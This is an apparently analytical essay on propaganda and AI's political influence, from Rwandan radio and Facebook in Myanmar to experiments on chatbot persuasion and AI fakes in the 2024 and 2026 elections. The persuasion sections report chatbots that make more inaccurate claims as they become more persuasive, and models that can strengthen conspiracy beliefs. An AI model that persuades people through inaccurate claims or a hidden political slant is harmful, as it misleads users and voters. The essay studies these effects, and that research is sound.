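Rwanda's hills made it possible to estimate the effect of the radio station RTLM, because a hill could block the signal to one village while a similar village nearby received it. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, predicted RTLM's coverage in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. A one standard deviation increase in coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. He attributes about 51,000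 participants nationwide to the station, or roughly 10% of the total.

People who heard the broadcasts seem to have recruited people who had not. Of the militia members whom Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to RTLM, about 6,000 joined in villages that received the signal and about 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages received it. An experiment that measured only the broadcasts' effect on each listener would have missed most of this increase in militia membership. Killing by civilians outside the militias showed no such spread between villages.

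The political scientist Scott Straus rejects the popular account that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. For *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he compared where and when people could hear the station RTLM with where and when the killing happened, studied its broadcasts, and interviewed perpetrators. He doubts that the broadcasts started the violence around the country or were responsible for most of the mobilisation. The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?* reports his conclusion that the station had at worst a "second-order impact", less than that of local leaders who recruited people face to face. In *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio Machete"* (2019), he grants that RTLM prompted certain attacks, especially around the capital, and may have spurred on some important local killers.

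The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If RTLM was responsible for 10% of the participants, 90% would have taken part without it. The recruitment of neighbours also fits Straus's emphasis on personal contact. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* noted of an earlier draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study that its method cannot disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Every village in the data was in a country whose government was already organising massacres, so the comparison cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done under a government that arrested killers.

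Danning raises a more basic objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that the availability of a broadcast is a doubtful measure of how many people listened, unless researchers know the population's habits well. There are no village-level figures for RTLM's audience, and only about a third of households owned a radio. If few people in the covered villages listened, either the broadcasts must have changed those few a great deal, or those few must have passed the message on, or something else about these villages explains the difference.

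Yanagizawa-Drott has partial answers. Coverage was unrelated to the other village characteristics he could check, and reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence. Neither check shows who was listening. The 10% estimate seems credible but more uncertain than the figure suggests. FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, published Danning's own summary on its site as *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. The title overstates the case, since doubts about one measure of one station's audience do not show that incitement is harmless.

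The comparison with the other station again suggests that control and content mattered more than radio itself. RTLM's founders belonged to the Hutu Power movement, and after the movement's leaders took over the government in April 1994, the station effectively spoke for the state. This made its promise that killers would go unpunished believable, as well as its threat to Hutus who refused to take part. So some of what looks like persuasion was accurate information about what the armed authorities wanted. An AI system that spread the same message without an army behind it could not offer the same assurance.

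### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook resembles AI more closely than print or radio does, because its software selects what each person sees. Harari uses Myanmar as an early example of algorithms making decisions with political consequences. In his account, Facebook's managers meant no harm but gave the software the goal of keeping users engaged, and it learned that outrage did this well.

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that the country's top generals should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It found that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as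 the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". In its written report, the mission was more cautious and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, published in 2018. The consultants found that people had used the platform to incite violence, and the company accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. Their assessment dealt mainly with what users posted and how the company moderated it. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that the company's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company, now called Meta, had substantially contributed to the abuses they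 suffered.

Solid evidence shows that the hatred was on the platform and that the company neglected it. Civil society groups had warned Facebook for years. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese at the start of 2015. In August 2018, Facebook removed dozens of accounts and pages linked to the army, including those of its commander-in-chief. The removed accounts and pages had almost 12 million followers in total. That October, The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run pages about entertainment and other harmless subjects, then used them to spread false stories about Muslims.

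Two further steps are inferences. The first is that the algorithms amplified the hatred. Amnesty based this partly on internal documents in which the company's staff acknowledged that systems designed for engagement promote inflammatory content. These documents make amplification in Myanmar very likely, but they mostly concern the platform in general. Records of what individual users in Myanmar saw, and why, would be much better evidence. The second inference is that amplification increased the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much violence would have happened without RTLM, but none of the three investigations made a similar estimate for Facebook.

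It is possible in principle to estimate social media's effect on violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where people used the platform heavily, and this difference shrank during internet and Facebook outages. Their results make it more plausible that social media contributed to mob violence in Myanmar, but are less relevant to violence by soldiers acting under orders.

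Myanmar's army probably did not need social media to expel the Rohingya in 2017, since it had already driven about 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and another 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. A 1982 law had excluded most Rohingya from citizenship, and deadly attacks on their communities in 2012 came before cheap mobile phones put most of the country online. Facebook may have mattered more by making other people in Myanmar approve of the 2017 campaign, or at least not object.

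Here, the army exploited a platform owned and controlled by a foreign company. The company could have stopped the army but for a long time made little effort to do so. The company's independence from the army did not protect the Rohingya, because the company wasn't paying attention.

The software Facebook used at the time mostly ranked and recommended what people had written. Current AI could also write the posts and run the fake pages, so a few soldiers might be able to do work that once took hundreds. The same technology can also process Burmese, so companies can no longer use the language barrier as an excuse for neglect. Their managers still decide whether to use it to find incitement in a small market.

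### Famine in the Soviet Union and China

Centralised control of information can also mislead the government that controls it. Harari's main example is Soviet collectivisation. From 1929, Stalin's officials forced peasants to give up their land and animals and join collective farms. They blamed resistance on kulaks, supposedly rich peasants who exploited the others, and gave each area a quota of kulaks to find. Harari retells the story of a village ordered to deport 17 kulak families. Nobody there was rich enough to qualify, but a committee sat through the night and chose 17 families.

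Harari compares these kulaks to witches, because in both cases officials created a category and then produced evidence that it existed. Leaders in Moscow received lists of names and could conclude that the countryside was full of enemies. Grain quotas worked similarly. Local officials who reported a poor harvest risked being accused of sabotage, and the state kept collecting and even exporting grain while the villages starved. Most estimates of deaths in the famine of the early 1930s fall between five and nine million.

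The government then hid evidence of what it had done. The 1937 census counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin had led the public to expect. He suppressed the results, and the police arrested the leading statisticians and shot several of them. A new census in 1939 produced a more acceptable total. Soviet officials who planned schools or food supplies from the published figures were then relying on statisticians who had been afraid to report a low population.

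Ignorance was only part of the cause, however, and may not have been the main part. Historians have long argued about whether Stalin deliberately used hunger against Ukrainians. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality*, the economists Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that death rates were higher in areas with more ethnic Ukrainians, and that differences in food production did not explain the gap. They attribute much of it to bias in government policy. If they are right, better reports from the villages would have saved fewer people than Harari's account suggests.

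The role of information is clearer in China. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly and farm in vast communes, local officials competed to report miraculous yields. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared cite estimates that the famine that followed killed 16.5 to 45 million people in the countryside. They found that the food left in rural areas would have been enough to prevent a severe famine if it had been evenly distributed. Death rates were also higher in regions that produced more food per person, the opposite of the pattern in other years.

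Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance based on its expected harvest, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust the quota when the harvest came in. An invented example shows why people in the most productive regions suffered most. Suppose two regions have equal populations and each person needs 180 kilograms of grain to survive. The state sets quotas that would leave each person 220 kilograms, but both harvests are 15% smaller than expected.

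| Kilograms per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 250 |
| Fixed quota | 280 | 30 |
| Actual harvest | 425 | 212.5 |
| Left to eat | 145 | 182.5 |

People in the fertile region starve, while those in the poor region have just enough to survive. Yet there is enough grain for everyone. If the state knew the true harvests and took about a tenth less in total, it could leave 180 kilograms for each person in both regions.

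The real government had reasons to fix its quotas in advance. News from the villages travelled slowly, and peasants or local officials might understate a harvest to keep more food. The state had made honest reports hard to recognise, so it relied on a rule that ignored all reports. Meng and colleagues conclude that this inflexibility was an important contributor to the deaths, but they do not claim that it caused the entire famine. Their conclusion casts some doubt on the idea that leaders would have helped if they had known.

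In July 1959, at a meeting of party leaders in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao removed him and started a campaign against others who shared his views. Officials learned to keep quiet, grain collection stayed high, and the worst year of the famine followed. Some officials also had a career incentive to collect more grain. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provincial leaders with stronger hopes of promotion took more grain from their provinces.

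AI could remove some of the causes of such a famine. Satellites and sensors can estimate a harvest without relying on frightened officials, and software could adjust quotas every week. A modern planner might never make the mistake in the table. But the technology would not have helped Peng, whose information was good enough. Mao had no reason to listen to him, and nobody in the party could make Mao change the policy. Officials who fear punishment can also still tamper with the data an AI system receives, or train it to report what the leader wants. Famine is therefore stronger evidence that a ruler without critics will misuse centralised AI than that the AI will be poorly informed.

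### The limits of analogy

People remember these cases because they ended in mass death. Estimating how dangerous a new medium is also requires counting the places that adopted it without disaster. About three-quarters of the cities in the witch-trial data never held a trial. Most of the dozens of countries with national radio in the 1930s did not use it to incite murder. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of villages can measure RTLM's effect in Rwanda, but not how often radio stations will have such an effect.

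Survivorship creates the opposite bias. Historians can exist only if humanity has survived, so they will never find a past case of human extinction, however high the risk was. The lack of one therefore doesn't show that humanity will always recover. The same bias partly affects evidence from smaller societies, since those that destroyed themselves completely left fewer records than those that recovered.

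Permanent tyranny is different, because people living under one could write about it. The historical record contains none so far. Witch trials became rare after about 1650, although printers kept producing more books than ever. After Nazi rule, western Germany became a democracy within a few years and eastern Germany after four decades. Rwanda's genocide ended within months. From 1961 the Chinese government imported grain and took less from the villages, and two decades later it dismantled the communes, although the party that had caused the famine stayed in power. The deaths in these cases were irreversible, and most of the Rohingya who fled Myanmar in 2017 are still in exile.

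These societies recovered, but the reasons are less reassuring. According to Leeson and Russ, witch trials declined because the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 fixed religious borders and left the churches less to compete for. Allied armies defeated the Nazis, and a rebel army defeated Rwanda's government. Recovery depended on enemies the persecutors could not reach, or on a change of mind among rulers who still needed peasants to grow their food. Hardly any of these societies corrected itself through open debate while the killing was going on.

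## Experiments on AI persuasion and group decisions

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence on opinion by experiment, which is impossible for a historical case such as Nazi radio's effect on the German election of March 1933. They randomly assign some volunteers to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others to chat about something neutral, then compare the two groups' opinions. Because only chance decides who hears the argument, a clear difference between the groups must come from the conversation. Most of these studies measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 5 points is an average shift of a twentieth of the scale.

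### Voters in three countries

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They published the results in Nature in December 2025. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that had instructions to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to that person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The Star's *Studies* (2025) mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek among those used.

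Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The first effect is about four times that of the advertisements researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because most had already made up their minds about Trump.

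About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. But feeling warmer towards a candidate does not necessarily mean voting for them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the social scientist Lisa Argyle as saying that the chatbot "doesn't change your view of your own candidate". News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one person in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, said their voting intention had changed.

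Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature's press release. Hiding the attempt might not have made it more dangerous. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found no difference between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

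*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in the same week and is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

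| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) | Shift without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

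Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model predicted would be most persuasive. This method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results have mixed implications for the concentration of power, because the largest gain came from training that only the developer controls, but a group with modest resources can achieve a good part of the effect itself.

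Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the chatbot versions tested. Chatbots that tried to appeal to the listener's moral values, or that first drew out the listener's views as some door-to-door canvassers do, persuaded fewer people than chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

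Harari expects AI to influence people through false intimacy and detailed knowledge of each person. The British results give little support to either mechanism, although nine-minute conversations are too short to form a friendship. The evidence on personal information is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study of short online debates, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 clearly outdid human opponents only when it had facts about the person it was debating. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British study's finding that tailoring helps a little is the most credible, because the study was far larger and could detect an effect of half a point.

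AI-written messages can also persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants who read AI-written arguments changed their attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. In the British study, however, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

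### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of human professionals on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning more true than false. But when the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

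The researchers found that conversations in which every feature favoured persuasion moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbot made 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

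When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing, so falsehood does not seem to be what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, suggested to Science News that chatbots make false claims because one that needs a very large number of facts eventually runs out of good ones. If he is right, truth has no built-in disadvantage in these conversations, which is somewhat more encouraging than Harari's claim that it tends to lose. But it has no clear advantage either, because listeners rarely notice the errors.

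Errors can also favour one side. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots instructed to be factual made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have learned. A company could therefore tilt a campaign unintentionally through the text it used to train its model.

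### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

None of this shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly on 6,923 people in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received about eight hours' pay for preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

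Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, moved it by about 14. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, below the AI average.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

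Speed explained most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A platform could therefore remove much of the AI's advantage by slowing chatbots down and shortening their replies, but users want long, quick answers for most other purposes.

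These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found in two experiments with more than 10,000 participants that chatbots built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots' instructions probably account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues told them to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, the style that performed poorly in the British study. The typical chatbot also wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation.

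The 2026 study also tested whether persuasion changed behaviour. Professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is real behaviour, but it is a much smaller commitment than changing one's vote or joining a strike. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that the conversations that change attitudes most are not always the ones that lead to political action.

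Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children four and a half months earlier were no more generous with a new bonus than anyone else. The 2025 British study found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

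### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction showed no sign of fading after two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

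This result is striking because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would hardly affect them. The effect also lasted longer than that of most political persuasion by AI, possibly because participants had learned specific answers to their own arguments and could remember them when the subject came up again.

Later experiments tested what the effect depends on. Waldron reports a finding by Rand, Pennycook and colleagues that AI-written arguments still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore seems to come from the arguments rather than from trust in AI. But people's view of the speaker still matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus of academic economists against common misconceptions, and it was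 less persuasive when people had reason to think it politically biased. A chatbot seen as partisan would therefore be less able to mislead its opponents, but also less able to correct them.

A more worrying follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026), found that when people were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a model could strengthen their belief about as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that truth has an advantage when somebody insists on accuracy, but whoever writes the model's instructions can choose not to insist on it.

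Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners cannot be relied on to insist on accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### AI in group decisions

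Persuasion experiments pair one person with one chatbot, but societies decide in groups, and AI can help a group find a position its members share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Small groups of British participants wrote down their views on a divisive question. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the one likely to win the most support. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it in response.

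More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were less divided after the discussion. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms and did not simply repeat the majority's opinion. That preference is modest, however, and participants never had to live with the policies they endorsed. A group that reaches agreement could still be wrong, and whoever controls such a mediator decides which possible compromises the group sees.

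AI can also give lighter help that leaves the writing to people. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during online arguments, and users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. The users' opponents reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Nobody changed their position on the policy. This may be a better outcome than consensus, because a democracy needs disagreement as well as trust.

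Experiments on brainstorming give clearer evidence of a drawback, which is that AI can make people's ideas more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reached a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025). When participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, several of those who had consulted ChatGPT gave their toys the same name, independently of one another.

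People who share an AI adviser can give more similar answers without giving worse ones. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant while they forecast real events. Their forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than those of people with a weaker assistant that offered no predictions, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that sharing an adviser made the group's combined forecast worse. This is the closest experimental test of the concern behind the Condorcet example, and its result is mildly reassuring. The participants did not copy the assistant blindly, and Landes and colleagues (2026) found the same for moral advice. But the forecasting study covered only a few questions, so it could easily have missed the rare case in which the adviser is badly wrong and everyone follows it.

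### From a laboratory effect to a population effect

Voters outside a study have to encounter a chatbot before it can persuade them. Researchers paid their participants to attend, whereas a campaign has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and 5 million of them oppose the candidate whom a chatbot promotes. The number of votes it moves is then

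opposing voters × share reached × share who switch × share of the effect left on polling day.

If everyone who reported a changed intention moved to the promoted candidate, Rand's figures suggest values of 4% and 10% for the share who switch. The American follow-up suggests that a third of the effect remains after a month. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so it changes the margin by two votes.

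| Opposing voters reached | Share who switch at first | Change in margin if they talk a month before | Change in margin if they talk the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.07 points | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 10% | 0.17 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 4% | 0.67 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 10% | 1.67 points | 5 points |

In the first row, the chatbot reaches 250,000 people, 10,000 of them switch candidates, and about 3,300 still support the new candidate a month later. That could decide only a very close election. Reaching ten times as many people has a larger effect than using a chatbot that is two and a half times as persuasive.

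Reaching people is also expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs 48 to 74 dollars with a chatbot and 100 dollars with ordinary campaign methods, but they judged ordinary methods much easier to expand. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, and that the risk would probably grow as more people used them.

The table doesn't account for the opposing candidate's campaign, and in almost all these experiments the chatbot argued without a rival. If both campaigns reached equal numbers of voters with equally good chatbots, their effects would roughly cancel, and voters might learn something from hearing both. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with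 60% without the debate. Unlike many political choices, though, those questions had a correct answer.

A chatbot that nobody thinks of as a campaigner may be a greater danger. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these ordinary conversations can shift political views. A company that gave its assistant a slight slant would easily reach people, and the effect would have little time to fade in users who came back every day. Even if rival parties had equal access to the best systems, the companies that built them could decide which positions the systems would argue for.

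No one knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Each one might move people a little further, or people might soon reach a limit, notice the slant and switch to a competitor. Benefits could also accumulate, since Luettgau and colleagues found in 2026 that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches did. The longest follow-up covers ten months and begins with only a few conversations, so no experiment has come close to testing how years of advice from the same source would affect a population.

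## Observed effects of AI on elections and public information

Since 2024, AI-made content has reached voters outside experiments. Researchers have counted the fakes they could find and mostly concluded that these did not change election results. But they mainly counted images, videos and false stories, whereas conversation was the most persuasive in experiments.

### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, according to *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this fear against every case of AI use in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected.

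In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody intended to deceive. Campaigns mostly used AI to improve their own material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used software to read out his typed messages in his own voice, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid reprisals from the government. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Fakes made without AI were also far more common. One American project that tracked false claims about the election found seven times as many of them as AI fakes, and in Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common.

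The best-known AI fake of 2024 was a phone call in which President Biden's cloned voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator could have recorded the same words without AI. AI did not drive two of the campaign's biggest false stories, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief.

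These comparisons show that deceivers did not need AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure how many people believed the crude fakes or the AI ones, so the crude fakes may have worked less well. They also considered the cost of only one fake at a time. Making ten thousand different videos without AI, at a few hundred dollars each, would cost millions. AI could make them for far less, though the saving only helps someone who can get that many videos watched.

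Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections between January 2023 and the run-up to the 2024 British election, according to TechInformed. They then identified 16 viral cases in the British election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined, Europarabct reports. The American campaign had far more, though the volume was still "relatively moderate", according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

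Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told the British Parliament that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Politicians and influencers spread far more falsehoods simply by stating them, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. An effect on the result is a demanding test, since a fake could lose a party many votes without changing who won. Stockwell also described harms that would not show up in vote counts. Some people could not tell whether election material was authentic, and pornographic deepfakes distressed the women politicians they depicted. One real candidate received abuse after an edited-looking profile picture started a rumour that the candidacy was fake.

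### From 2025 to the American midterms

More than 100 national elections were scheduled for 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes people using AI that year to run financial scams, try to keep voters at home and spread disinformation that was harder to debunk. It also describes attempts to corrupt the data chatbots rely on.

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of advertisements made at least partly with AI. The table combines the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) with later totals from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

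| Count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | not given | about $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| Last weekend of the campaign | close to 300 | over $187 million |

The growth is large, but the sum is small by the standards of American elections. The 2024 cycle cost more than 15 billion dollars, and 187 million is little more than 1% of that. The project considers its totals too low. It finds ads through press reports, disclaimers and its own staff. The staff can miss AI that looks real, and only 27% of the ads in the October count carried a disclaimer.

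More than 90% of the money supported Republicans. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. Both men won, in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted. A Democratic strategist suggested in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that the ads were often too absurd to work.

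The headline presents strategists' opinions as a finding. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and nobody would notice a shift of one or two points in a landslide. Even absurd ads can mislead viewers. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) describes an ad against a North Carolina candidate who owns a yoga studio. Although the ad carried a disclaimer and showed an AI version of her in poses that no human body could hold, supporters asked her why she had agreed to be filmed.

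Foreign governments also tried to influence the vote, but their efforts appeared minimal. According to CNA, the analysis firm Graphika found that most of the attention three China-linked groups of accounts received came from within their own circles. Swenson (2026) reports in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* that AI videos linked to Russia attacked two Democratic Senate candidates. X removed the original posts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

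*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of them before OpenAI stopped the effort.

### Why more falsehood need not mean more belief

Even before 2024, Simon and Altay expected AI to have little effect on elections. They argue that AI can mislead more voters only if it adds more false material than reliable material, people see the false material, and it changes their minds. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument but think the main obstacle is getting voters' attention, because voters have limited time and campaigns already flood them with messages. Most people follow a few news sources they trust, so they rarely see a fake from an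 unknown account.

A review of behavioural research by Budak and colleagues (2024), quoted by Simon and Altay, found that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek it out. Average exposure can therefore mislead. Suppose a million voters view false stories ten million times during a campaign, or ten times each on average. If 2% of the voters account for 90% of the views, each of those 20,000 people sees 450 stories, while everyone else sees about one. Producing twice as many stories would change little, because the 20,000 have no time for more and the others are not interested.

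The quality of a fake matters less than one might expect, for a similar reason. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people are less sceptical of a claim that fits what they already think, so a crude fake is enough to convince them. People who disagree with the claim are very hard to convince, even with a perfect fake.

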